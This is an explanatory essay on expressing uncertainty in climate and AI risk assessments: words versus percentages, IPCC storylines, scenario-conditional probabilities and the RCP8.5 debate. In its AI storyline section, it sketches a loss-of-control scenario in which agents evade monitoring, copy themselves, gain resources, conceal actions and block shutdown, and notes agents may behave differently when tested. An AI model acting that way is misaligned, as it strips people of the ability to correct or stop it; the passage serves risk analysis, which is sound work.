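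Words are also easier to agree on. If one IPCC author thinks a finding is 70% likely and another thinks 95%, both can accept "likely", but neither would accept the other's number. Budescu and colleagues recognise this advantage but suspect that readers' interpretations often differ by more than the authors' opinions do, in which case the word creates more disagreement than it settles. Kent's board had the same problem with "serious possibility". Printing "likely (66–100%)" would still let the two IPCC authors agree, and it would show readers how wide the range is.

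Numbers can be ambiguous too. Ho and colleagues point out that people can take a single figure as a minimum, a maximum, an approximation or an exact value. A reader who sees "70%" may not know whether the author would also have accepted 65%.

### How numbers change decisions

If numbers make weak judgements look scientific, they might encourage officials to take risks. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them senior military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online. In one experiment, participants considered imaginary proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local security forces. Some read the chances in words and others as percentages. They then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the proposal and for waiting until they had more information.

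People were more cautious when likelihoods were given as numbers instead of words. Among 199 officials who considered only the hostage rescue, average support for it was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers, and average support for waiting was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. Online participants were also less willing to act when given numbers. Among the other 208 officials, who considered all three proposals, the overall effect on support was small and not statistically significant.

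One possible reason is that people can do arithmetic with numbers. The 199 officials who read words learned that the hostages were "likely" to be in the compound and that, if they were, a rescue was "very likely" to succeed, which sounds promising. Those who read numbers saw 65% and 80%, which multiply to a 52% chance of rescuing the hostages. The words may also have suggested higher chances than the numbers did. The Illinois volunteers' median estimate for "very likely" was 86% when they saw no numbers, compared with the 80% given to the officials.

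Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the officials were weighing the risks more carefully or disliked relying on numbers. More caution isn't always better, since hostages can die while officials wait. But the experiment is good evidence against the fear that giving officials numbers makes them more likely to act.

The result of their other experiment favours words. Participants estimated the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true, most of which the researchers could check, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages, and others chose from seven terms. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse on average than those who used words, because they gave too many estimates close to 0% or 100%. The gap depended on how the researchers converted the words into numbers, and the smallest gap for officials was 6%.

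This is consistent with the rounding study. The tournament forecasters all gave percentages, which the researchers later converted into bands, so nobody had to pick a word. In the new experiment, choosing from seven terms may have restrained people who would otherwise have written "99%". People with above-average accuracy did about equally well with either format, and the difference came mainly from the weakest performers. An agency that asks its analysts for numbers should therefore expect some of them to be overconfident at first.

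Training could help with that. In the tournament, a one-hour course made volunteers better at using fine distinctions, while their education and skill with numbers made little difference. Kent's "poets" may therefore have less reason to avoid percentages than they thought. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements.

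## How do climate assessments report severe outcomes of low or unknown likelihood?

A "likely" range can leave out up to a third of the probability, and the worst outcomes are usually in the part it leaves out. Suppose a port has a 95% chance of a sea-level rise that would cost it $1 billion, and a 5% chance of a much larger rise that would cost it $50 billion. Its expected loss is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50 = $3.45 billion,

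and the larger rise accounts for $2.5 billion of that, or 72%. An assessment that described only the likely range would be accurate, but it would leave out most of the risk.

In *Climate Science Needs to Take Risk Assessment Much More Seriously* (2019), the climate scientist Rowan Sutton argued that the IPCC's Working Group I concentrated too much on which outcomes were most likely, when risk also depends on how bad an outcome would be. *Climate Change 2021*, Working Group I's part of the Sixth Assessment, acknowledged that earlier reports had mostly assessed the very likely range of warming and that a full risk assessment must also consider larger changes. It therefore gave more space to "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" and described some of them through storylines.

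### Low or not well known

An outcome belongs in this category if its probability is "low or not well known" and its effects could be severe. The definition therefore covers both outcomes known to be unlikely and outcomes whose probability is poorly known. Geologists know roughly how often large volcanic eruptions happened over the past 2,500 years, so they can say that several huge ones within a few decades would be unlikely. Nobody has a comparable record for the collapse of an ice sheet, and its probability could turn out to be fairly high. Calling such an outcome "low-likelihood" can be falsely reassuring.

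*Chapter 1* of the IPCC's 2021 volume, which sets out its terms, uses "deep uncertainty" for cases of unknown likelihood. In these cases, experts don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, which probabilities to use, or how to value the possible outcomes.

Working Group I had high confidence that these outcomes become more probable as the world warms, which gives governments a reason to limit warming even if the probability is unknown. It also had high confidence that abrupt changes such as much faster Antarctic melting "cannot be ruled out". The second statement is very weak, since it would be true whether the probability was 0.01% or 40%.

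### Storylines

A storyline is a physically consistent account of how an outcome could come about, and it need not include a probability. Working Group I used one for climate sensitivity above 5°C, the top of its very likely range. For sensitivity to be that high, several things would all have to be true. Air pollution must have hidden a lot of past warming, or changing patterns of ocean temperature must strengthen future warming, or both. Clouds must also amplify warming strongly, and scientists must have substantially misread the evidence from ancient climates. Working Group I judged each of these unlikely or very unlikely, but could not exclude any of them.

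It then used the climate models that project the most warming to describe such a world. With very high emissions, the Arctic would warm by more than 10°C from today's temperatures by the end of the century. With low emissions, much of Eurasia and North America would still warm by 2°C to 3°C, about 40% more than the best estimate. Even if countries kept to a carbon budget that would probably limit global warming to 2°C, warming could still reach 2.5°C or more. Governments can use these projections to check whether their plans would still work if warming were this severe, without first estimating how likely that is.

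It would be hard to get a combined probability by multiplying the probabilities of the conditions, because they may not be independent. If three conditions each have a 20% chance, the chance of all three is 0.8% if they are independent, but 20% if a common cause makes them always occur together.

Storylines are also useful for studying past events. To learn how climate change affected a particular flood, researchers can force a climate model to reproduce that day's weather pattern in a warmer and a cooler world. *Reconciling risk-based and storyline attribution with Bayes theorem* (2024) treats this as a special case of conditional probability, in which the researchers fix the conditions in advance. The probability of reaching an outcome by a particular route is

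P(conditions) × P(outcome, given the conditions).

A storyline describes what follows from the conditions and leaves the first factor blank.

*The Scenario Culture* (2019) goes further and argues that putting a probability on a scenario is often questionable. The real future will almost certainly differ from any scenario in some detail. It is also hard to write scenarios that cover every possibility, so there is no fixed total that their probabilities should add up to. The paper mentions ranking scenarios by plausibility as a simpler alternative.

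Each detail that an author adds to a storyline makes it less probable, because one more thing has to happen, but often makes it more convincing. A reader who treats a storyline as a forecast will therefore probably overestimate the risk, so storylines work best as tests for plans.

### Two metres of sea-level rise

Under very high emissions, Working Group I projected, with medium confidence, a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, compared with the 1995–2014 average. The top of the likely range for 2150 was 1.88 metres. The group added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 could not be ruled out.

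The difference comes mainly from the ice sheets. In parts of Antarctica, glaciers rest on rock below sea level that slopes downward inland. Floating ice shelves hold these glaciers back. If warm water breaks up the shelves, the glaciers speed up and their edges retreat into deeper water. The ice there is thicker and flows out faster, which causes more retreat. Scientists call this marine ice sheet instability.

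A second process, marine ice cliff instability, may begin if an ice shelf disintegrates quickly and leaves a cliff too tall to support its own weight. When the cliff collapses, it exposes another behind it. Greenland could also lose ice faster than the models project. Working Group I estimated that these processes together could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100.

It left them out of the likely range because it had too little confidence in the projections. The range therefore means "likely, if these processes stay small", which a reader who sees only the numbers won't know. Suppose the range has a 66% chance of being right if the processes stay small, and no chance if they don't. If there is a 20% chance that they become large, the range has only a

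0.8 × 66% = 53%

chance of being right, which is no longer "likely" on the IPCC's own scale. Working Group I explains the omission in its technical summary, but even a careful reader can't make this correction without knowing how probable the processes are.

Working Group I published some numbers for the storyline. In projections that include ice cliff instability and a formal survey of experts, the 83rd percentile for 2150 is 4.8 metres and the 95th is 5.4 metres. Normally, this would mean a 17% chance of exceeding 4.8 metres, but Working Group I labelled these projections "low confidence" and kept them apart from the likely range. An engineer can test a design against these heights but should not treat the 17% as a reliable probability.

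The report also gives the years in which the sea might pass a certain height. If the poorly understood ice processes are left out, a rise of half a metre is likely to come between about 2070 and 2090 with very high emissions, and between about 2080 and 2170 with low emissions. These dates help planners because the sea will keep rising for centuries. A city that will eventually need a higher wall can build foundations strong enough to support it, then monitor the ice to decide when to raise the wall.

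### From "very unlikely" to "medium confidence"

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north. The water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Meltwater and rain dilute the salt in the northern Atlantic, and warming makes the water lighter still, so less of it sinks. If the circulation collapsed, northern Europe would become much colder and tropical rainfall would shift.

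In 2007 and 2013, the IPCC's Working Group I called an abrupt collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation this century "very unlikely", meaning a probability of at most 10%. In 2021, it wrote that there was "medium confidence that there will not be an abrupt collapse before 2100". It called a weakening of the circulation "very likely" under every emissions scenario, but had low confidence in how large the weakening would be.

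The change followed the 2010 guidance, which normally reserves likelihood terms for findings with at least high confidence. But it removed the 10% limit without replacing it. A reader who remembered the 2000 confidence scale, on which "medium" meant 33% to 67%, might even conclude that a collapse was about as likely as not.

Other readers have added a likelihood themselves. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, reports the IPCC's view as "unlikely". Midgley, Monteiro and Thornton, of Stellenbosch University in South Africa, give it as "unlikely" in one passage and "very unlikely" in another. These readings are understandable, because the IPCC's summary lists "abrupt ocean circulation changes" among its low-likelihood outcomes. But the sentence that governments approved uses neither "unlikely", which means a probability of at most 33%, nor "very unlikely", which means at most 10%.

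Working Group I was more certain about the effects of a collapse of the circulation. This would "very likely" cause abrupt shifts in regional weather, such as weaker African and Asian monsoons and a drier Europe. The working group rated the collapse and its consequences separately, in line with the guidance.

Research since then has reached different conclusions. In 2025, Jonathan Baker of the Met Office, the UK's weather service, led a study that ran 34 climate models under extreme conditions, such as four times as much carbon dioxide. Human Progress' *Vital Atlantic Ocean currents are unlikely to completely collapse this century* reports that the circulation slowed by 20% to 80% but did not collapse completely in any model, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. The Met Office's *Climate change* presents this as support for the IPCC's statement. World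 Energy Data's *Total collapse of vital Atlantic currents unlikely this century, study finds* adds that models may be more stable than the real ocean, and that the study doesn't rule out a collapse after 2100.

A few months later, Drijfhout and colleagues examined model simulations that ran beyond 2100. In many of them, especially those with high emissions, the northern part of the circulation shut down gradually over 50 to 100 years. According to Midgley and colleagues, Drijfhout's team concluded that a shutdown should no longer count as a low-likelihood outcome. This is consistent with the IPCC's sentence, which covers only an abrupt collapse before 2100, but it suggests that the sentence leaves out an important part of the risk.

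In April 2026, Valentin Portmann and colleagues compared the models with ocean measurements and projected that the circulation would weaken by about half by 2100. Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'* gives their range as 43% to 59%, and quotes Laura Jackson of the Met Office saying that it is still an open question which projections are most likely. In Ta Nea's *Κλιματικός συναγερμός* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf says that the risk of collapse, once put at 5%, now seems to be above 50%. Portmann's study projected weakening, not collapse, so this figure also depends on Rahmstorf's judgement of what that much weakening would lead to.

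In July, a study using 21 computer simulations estimated a 10% to 23% chance that a collapse is already unavoidable. Phil Holden, one of the researchers, called this a significant possibility, according to *Zbogom blagoj europskoj klimi* on the Croatian news site tportal. Baker called the study valuable but warned that its model has limitations.

These estimates seem to conflict, but they concern different events:

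| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2021 | Abrupt collapse before 2100 | Medium confidence that it won't happen |
| Baker, 2025 | Collapse this century | Unlikely |
| Drijfhout and colleagues, 2025 | Gradual shutdown, mostly completed after 2100 | No longer low-likelihood |
| Rahmstorf, 2026 | Collapse, with no date given | Above 50% |
| Holden and colleagues, 2026 | Collapse already unavoidable | 10–23% |

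In Holden's simulations, the collapse came an average of 84 years after the point of no return. If the real ocean behaved the same way and passed that point in 2050, the collapse would come in about 2134. Baker could then be right that there will be no collapse this century, even if Rahmstorf is right that there will probably be one. A government deciding on emissions needs to know when a collapse might become unavoidable, which the IPCC's sentence doesn't address.

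That sentence will remain the IPCC's position until it publishes another assessment. Midgley and colleagues propose that the IPCC issue provisional updates between reports when the balance of evidence shifts. This would keep readers better informed, but if the IPCC had updated its wording after each of these studies, it would have changed direction several times in two years.

### Is the worst case neglected or exaggerated?

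In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues argue that these efforts don't go far enough. They ask whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction, and call this question "dangerously underexplored". They note that changes in climate played a part in the fall of earlier societies and in the five great mass extinctions. This is evidence that such changes can be dangerous, but it doesn't show how a modern society would cope with one.

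Kemp and colleagues also argue that the distribution of possible warming has a "fat tail", meaning that extreme values are more probable than under a bell curve. The formula for climate sensitivity, *S* = 3.93/*λ*, shows how this can happen. Suppose two distributions of *S* both have a median of 3.4°C and a 5% chance of exceeding 5°C. If *S* itself follows a bell curve, the chance that it exceeds 7°C is about 0.01%. If *λ* follows a bell curve instead, the chance is about 0.4%, nearly forty times as high. An assessment that reported only the chance of exceeding 5°C would describe both distributions in the same words. The difference could matter a great deal because Kemp and colleagues also expect damage to rise faster than temperature.

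Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated. They objected that researchers already study extreme scenarios extensively, and that many of these scenarios assume emissions that no longer look plausible. A reader who remembers "2 metres by 2100" may forget that Working Group I gave this figure only for very high emissions.

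Their objection is strong against studies that reach a catastrophe by assuming extreme emissions, but weaker against studies of how badly the climate might respond to moderate emissions. In the high-warming storyline, warming reaches 2.5°C or more even when countries meet a target meant to hold it to 2°C, and in some of the models Drijfhout and colleagues studied, the Atlantic circulation shuts down even with low emissions. Authors can meet much of the objection by always stating the assumed emissions next to the outcome.

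### A storyline for AI catastrophe

An AI assessment could use the same format. Like rapid ice loss, an AI catastrophe would be severe, and nobody has a reliable probability for it. This table sets out a version of the sea-level storyline beside one for loss of control over AI:

| | Rapid sea-level rise | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditions** | Very high emissions; warm water reaches the ice shelves | Developers give capable AI agents wide access to computers and money; some agents pursue aims that nobody intended |
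| **Steps** | Shelves break up; glaciers speed up; ice cliffs collapse | Agents evade monitoring, copy themselves to outside computers, gain resources and block attempts to stop them |
| **Early signs** | Thinner shelves and faster glaciers | Agents that exceed their permissions or conceal what they did |
| **Points of intervention** | Cut emissions; build higher defences | Restrict access; delay release; shut the agents down while people still can |
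| **Outcome** | Nearly 2 metres by 2100 | People permanently lose the ability to correct the systems |

The format requires an author to explain how one step leads to the next, which a probability of catastrophe alone doesn't. Critics can then dispute a particular step, and a government can see where it might interrupt the sequence. Researchers have begun to plan this way for the Atlantic circulation. *Atlantin merivirrat heikkenevät oletettua voimakkaammin*, a report in the Finnish newspaper Kansan Uutiset, describes a proposal for the Nordic countries to build a warning system and tighten their emissions targets as the risk of collapse grows. An AI assessment could likewise list the signs that should lead a developer to restrict an agent's access.

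People make many of the choices in an AI storyline and, unlike ice, they have motives, so a plausible storyline has to include reasons for those choices. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, offers a useful test. Each action must be possible when it occurs and must serve the goals of whoever takes it, and each event must be causally connected to the rest of the story. A company might give an agent access to its servers to save staff time. If the company then ignores repeated warnings, the storyline has to include a reason, such as fear of losing customers to a rival.

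As *Polyscene* acknowledges, the test is only as good as the goals the analyst assigns. An analyst can make a reasonable guess at the goals of companies and governments. But the goals an advanced AI system would have are one of the main things experts disagree about, so a storyline can pass the test just because its author chose convenient goals for the AI.

Climate scientists can also check their storylines against physical limits and past climates. Ice sheets can't add more water to the sea than they contain. Even in the warmest periods of the past 55 million years, the sea was only about 70 metres higher than today. About 125,000 years ago, when the world was roughly as warm as it is now, it was probably 5 to 10 metres higher. Midgley and colleagues describe how a flood of fresh water disrupted the Atlantic circulation about 12,000 years ago and Europe cooled sharply.

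AI has no equivalent of these records. The supply of chips and electricity limits how many AI systems can run at once, but developers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware, and no known scientific law limits what a system could do with that hardware. People compare AI with nuclear weapons, pandemics or the arrival of a more intelligent species, and disagree about which comparison is apt. None of these is an earlier case of the same thing, in the way that the warm period 125,000 years ago is for the ice sheets.

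Climate scientists can't make a real ice sheet collapse to study it, but AI researchers can put an AI agent in a controlled setting and see whether it hides a forbidden action. They could therefore rate the early steps of a storyline on direct evidence, even if they had no basis for rating the last ones. However, an agent may behave differently outside a test, and no experiment can safely include the whole sequence.

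Early signs may also be less dependable for AI than for ice. Some natural systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, and scientists can measure this slowdown. The IPCC warns that such signals can fail when conditions change quickly, because the system lags behind. *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor That Could Trigger an Atlantic Ocean* (Utrecht University, SciTechDaily, 2026) reports that the speed of warming could determine whether the Atlantic circulation collapses. If AI capabilities improve faster than researchers can test them, a dangerous ability could be in use before anyone sees a sign of it.

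Any set of storylines will also leave something out. The hole in the ozone layer surprised scientists even though they already knew some of the relevant chemistry. If an AI assessment described three routes to catastrophe and governments blocked all three, the remaining risk would come from routes that nobody had thought of.

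## How can a likelihood be stated when the outcome depends on human choices?

The IPCC estimates how much the world would warm if emissions followed a given pathway, but it doesn't estimate how likely people are to follow that pathway. In 2021, for example, Working Group I concluded that warming by 2081–2100 was very likely to be 2.1°C to 3.5°C with intermediate emissions, and 3.3°C to 5.7°C with very high emissions.

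These are scenario-conditional likelihoods, meaning probabilities that hold only if people follow a stated course of action. To get an overall probability, one would multiply each of them by the probability of its pathway and add up the results:

P(outcome) = sum of P(pathway) × P(outcome, given the pathway).

The IPCC assigns no probability to the emissions pathway, P(pathway), much as a storyline assigns none to its conditions. Physics and past climates provide evidence about how the climate responds to a tonne of carbon dioxide, but future emissions depend on prices, inventions and laws, and partly on what governments do after reading the IPCC's reports. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, from 2000, recommends scenarios for systems that are "inherently unpredictable" or scientifically very uncertain. It presents 40 scenarios, produced with six computer models, and deliberately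 identifies none as the most likely.

### The dispute of 2001

Stephen Schneider, who had co-written the IPCC's first guidance on uncertainty, objected to this omission. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), he argued that we must assess how likely global warming is before we can combat it. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises the argument that if experts don't do this, decision-makers will supply their own probabilities without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases.

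In July 2001, two climate modellers had already estimated probabilities by combining 35 of the scenarios and treating them all as equally likely. The result depends on how many scenarios of each kind people happened to write, so equal weighting isn't neutral. Suppose 10 of the 35 lead to extreme warming. Extreme warming then has a probability of 29%. If another team publishes ten slight variations on those ten, the probability rises to 44%, although nothing about the world has changed.

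Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had led the work on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. In their view, human choices, unlike throws of a die, are not random events with measurable frequencies. The IPCC's summary adds that when experts don't know or disagree about how a system works, the probabilities they give may misrepresent how uncertain they are.

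Analysts can sensibly put a probability on a human choice. Canadian intelligence analysts did it well when they forecast whether governments would go to war. But most such forecasts look months ahead, while an emissions pathway runs for 80 years or more. In an emissions forecast made in 2001, a lucky guess about one technology could have mattered more than skill.

The reply is strongest for readers who make the choice themselves. A finance minister deciding whether to tax carbon gains nothing from learning that experts give a 40% chance that she will. She needs to know what would happen with and without the tax. A port engineer can't set the world's emissions, but he has to decide how high to build a sea wall. If nobody gives him probabilities for the emissions pathways, he will have to guess them. Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that the minister doesn't need these probabilities, but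 the IPCC also writes for readers like the engineer, who do need them, as Schneider argued.

The argument for scenarios is also practical. In lecture slides, Van Vuuren and Riahi contrast two methods. In one, researchers choose a best guess and a range for every input to a model, which gives a best guess and a range for the outcome. In the other, they write storylines around the main uncertainties and choose inputs that fit together. The first method can produce odd combinations of inputs if researchers forget that, say, population growth and income are related. The second avoids these combinations but offers no way to tell how much of the range of possible futures the storylines cover.

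### The highest pathway

Schneider's warning came true for RCP8.5, a pathway named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches in 2100. RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), a reply by climate scientists to recent criticism, describes how researchers chose it. From 2007, they wanted a few pathways that would span 99% of the scenarios already published, so that climate modellers could start work quickly. They planned to work out plausible social and economic assumptions later. They included RCP8.5 because it was at the edge of the published range, but many researchers came to call it "business as usual", which sounds like a forecast.

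Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020). They argued that the pathway needed an implausibly large expansion of coal and had become highly unlikely, so researchers should stop presenting it as the expected result of taking no further action. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy replied the same year, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway's. This is fair evidence that the pathway was useful for studying the near future, but it helps little in predicting coal use in 2100, because all the pathways start from the same point and take decades to separate.

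The IPCC partly departed from its practice in 2021, when the first chapter of Working Group I's volume reported that the likelihood of the highest emissions scenarios is considered low, given developments in the energy sector. "Low" isn't a term on the IPCC's likelihood scale, so a reader can't tell whether it means 30% or 1%.

Others still defended the old label. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, quotes two prominent scientists, Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, who wrote in 2021 that it was still "100% accurate" to describe RCP8.5 as business as usual "with no climate policies in place". That could be true of a world without climate policies, but many governments had such policies by 2021, and most people who read "business as usual" would not have noticed the condition.

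### The scenarios for the Seventh Assessment

Climate modellers run their models on a shared set of scenarios for each IPCC cycle. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues set out the new ones in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026). The new set leaves out the previous highest emissions pathway, which they consider implausible because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, reports that the seven new scenarios lead to 1.6°C to 3.3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 1.5°C to 4.7°C for the previous set. None of the new scenarios assumes a world without climate policy.

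"Implausible" is itself a vague judgement of probability. Yet Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to assign probabilities to the remaining scenarios. *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) quotes them as saying that even the Medium scenario, in which governments continue their present policies, should not count as "most likely". The High scenario requires a "deep" departure from current trends. An engineer can reasonably infer that High is less probable than Medium, but must guess by how much.

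Even the limits of the range are hard to set. According to Pielke, the High scenario involved 4,349 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels by 2100 in the preliminary version of April 2026, and 3,438 billion tonnes in the final version of July. The final figure is about a fifth lower than the preliminary one, and less than half the 7,380 billion tonnes of the old top scenario.

The change quickly became political. President Trump declared "good riddance" to RCP8.5 on social media, and Carbon Brief's *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario* (2026) responded to this and other posts. RealClimate answers such critics that scientists had planned the update for years, and that they update scenarios because what people will do is hard to predict. This is why climate scientists call their results projections rather than predictions.

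Critics and defenders also disagree about why the pathway is implausible. Van Vuuren and colleagues think it *became* implausible, partly through policy. Pielke denies that policy or cheap renewables were the reason, and Robson claims in a polemical blog post, *RIP RCP8.5*, that it was never plausible. The researchers of 2007 didn't give the pathway a probability, so critics can't say whether their estimate was too high at the time, and each side can assume a number that suits its argument.

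Severe warming is still a risk without the highest emissions. Hausfather reports that, under the Medium scenario, warming reaches 2.9°C in 2100 and has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. That chance is also conditional on the scenario.

### Two assessors of AI catastrophe

An assessment of AI would face the same choice about what to print. Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. Two assessors, Ana and Ben, agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% if developers use weak safeguards and 2% if they use strong ones. Ana thinks there is a 70% chance that the safeguards will be weak, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. Their overall probabilities are

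Ana: 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 2% = 14.6%

Ben: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%.

If a report printed only 14.6% and 5.6%, readers would probably conclude that Ana and Ben disagree about how dangerous AI is. In fact they disagree only about what people will do. A third assessor, Cara, makes the problem clearer. She thinks safeguards make no difference and gives 14.6% either way:

| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
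| Catastrophe, if safeguards are weak | 20% | 20% | 14.6% |
| Catastrophe, if safeguards are strong | 2% | 2% | 14.6% |
| Chance that safeguards are weak | 70% | 20% | any |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 14.6% | 5.6% | 14.6% |

Suppose a government is considering a law that would lower the chance of weak safeguards by ten percentage points. By Ana's numbers, the law would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 × (20% − 2%) = 1.8 percentage points. By Ben's numbers, the reduction would be the same, and by Cara's there would be none. The totals are therefore misleading for this decision, because they show Ana agreeing with Cara and disagreeing with Ben.

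A report that printed only the 20% and the 2% would leave out the total, which some readers need. A small country with no AI developers, like the port engineer, can't choose the safeguards, and how much it should spend on preparing for a disaster depends on the total. People would also quote the 20% to alarm or the 2% to reassure without stating the condition attached to it, as happened with "business as usual". The report should therefore print all four rows, which take up little space.

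### Forecasts that change what people do

Another weakness of overall probabilities is that publishing one can make it wrong. If governments believe Ana's 14.6% and respond by requiring strong safeguards, the chance of catastrophe falls. Her forecast is then too high, even though it was reasonable when she made it.

In principle, she could allow for this. Suppose she expects that each percentage point of risk she publishes will lower the chance of weak safeguards by 2.5 points from its starting level of 70%. If she publishes 14.6%, the chance of weak safeguards falls to 33.5% and the risk to about 8%. To find a forecast *x* that will still be right after people have read it, she solves

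*x* = 0.02 + 0.18 × (0.7 − 2.5*x*),

which gives *x* ≈ 10.1%. If she publishes that, the chance of weak safeguards falls to about 45% and the risk really is 10.1%.

But nobody knows the 2.5, and even its sign is uncertain. A frightening forecast could persuade a government that AI is powerful enough to be worth racing for, which would weaken safeguards. Ana's published number would also depend on her guess about its own publicity, so readers would struggle to interpret it. The 20% and the 2% mostly avoid this problem because they already assume what people do. If the two kinds of number appear together, the total should include a date and the policies it assumes.

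### How AI differs from emissions

Billions of people and firms produce emissions, and their power stations and cars last for years, so total emissions usually change slowly. AI development is much more concentrated. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. One company's decision to release a system could therefore move the world from one scenario to another, which makes the probability of a scenario harder to estimate from past trends. This concentration also means that some readers of the assessment will be making the choice themselves, like the finance minister, and the conditional probabilities are more useful to them.

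AI also changes faster. Modellers replace the climate scenarios every six or seven years. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would double 10 to 18 times in six years, and a scenario written at the start would be of little use by the end. But frequent replacement also has costs. Fakhruddin and Sillmann, in *The costs of shifting scenarios*, estimate that changes in terminology between IPCC reports cost around $200 million, and ask the IPCC to keep its vocabulary stable. An AI assessment could revise its numbers often while keeping the names and definitions of its scenarios.

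The largest difference is that nobody knows how well AI safeguards would work. Cutting emissions limits warming, and scientists can say roughly by how much. The UN panel finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. Suppose there is only an even chance that strong safeguards work, and that if they fail the risk is the same as with weak ones. The risk with strong safeguards is then

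0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

Ana's total rises from 14.6% to 17.3%, and Ben's rises from 5.6% to 12.8%. The gap between them halves because developers' choices matter less if the safeguards may fail. The condition that defines the second scenario should be something that people can choose and others can check, such as a particular set of tests and access controls. Doubt about whether those measures work belongs in the conditional probability. Defining the scenario as "effective safeguards" would avoid that doubt, but it would be close to defining it as the scenario without a catastrophe.

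### Scenario exercises for AI

In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science described five scenarios for AI in 2030, which differ in how capable AI is, who controls it and how people use it. In one of them, AI falls short of expectations. The OECD has since set out four trajectories to 2030 that it considers plausible, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Such scenarios help officials check whether a policy would work in several different futures. But an official who can prepare for only one of them will have to estimate the probabilities herself, as Schneider predicted for climate.

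Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did ask for probabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI professionals, 38 "superforecasters" and 401 members of the public. Participants read about slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, while in the rapid one it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. They gave a probability for each scenario, then forecast the US economy under each scenario and overall. For the economists, the results were:

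| AI progress by 2030 | Average probability | Median forecast of annual growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| Overall | | 2.5% |

Weighting the three forecasts by their probabilities gives about 2.5%, which matches the overall forecast. Readers can see the conditional forecasts, the weights and the total, and can substitute their own weights.

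Karger and colleagues then calculated where the spread in the economists' growth forecasts came from:

| Source of the spread | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

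The UN panel cites this study and notes that the vast majority of expert disagreement is within scenarios. That is correct, since the two kinds of disagreement add up to 16.4%, of which 16.1 points lie within scenarios. But most of the variance isn't disagreement at all. It comes from individual economists who don't know what will happen. (The panel also makes a mistake with another number. Its main text gives AI's contribution to productivity growth as about 1.2% a year by 2030. In the study, 1.2% is the forecast for all such growth, compared with 0.97% in 2025.)

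The economists disagree a good deal about whether AI will advance. A quarter of them gave slow progress a probability of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The panel therefore goes too far when it concludes that the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, "not whether AI advances". This disagreement hardly affects the economists' growth forecasts, because they expect fairly similar growth in all three scenarios. Ana and Ben, by contrast, give the same conditional probabilities as each other, but those probabilities differ greatly between scenarios, so they disagree only about which scenario will happen. The survey is therefore poor evidence about where experts on catastrophe disagree, and someone would have to ask them to find out.

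The survey has limits even for economics. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 completed it. Two economists who both imagined "rapid" progress may have pictured different systems, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it is small, because participants' written explanations were broadly consistent. They also warn that a world with rapid progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways, so the gap between two conditional forecasts doesn't measure the effect of AI alone. The same warning applies to Ana's 20% and 2%. Developers may be more likely to choose strong safeguards when they aren't racing each other, and part of the difference between her two figures would then come from the absence of a race.

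The scenarios also described only what AI can do. The researchers told participants that regulation and social norms might delay its use, but let them make their own assumptions about both. Some of the disagreement about each scenario may therefore be about human choices. A survey on catastrophe could specify safeguards as well as capabilities, but combining three levels of capability with two of safeguards would require six forecasts for every question. This survey already took eight hours on average.

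## How do medicine and food safety grade evidence?

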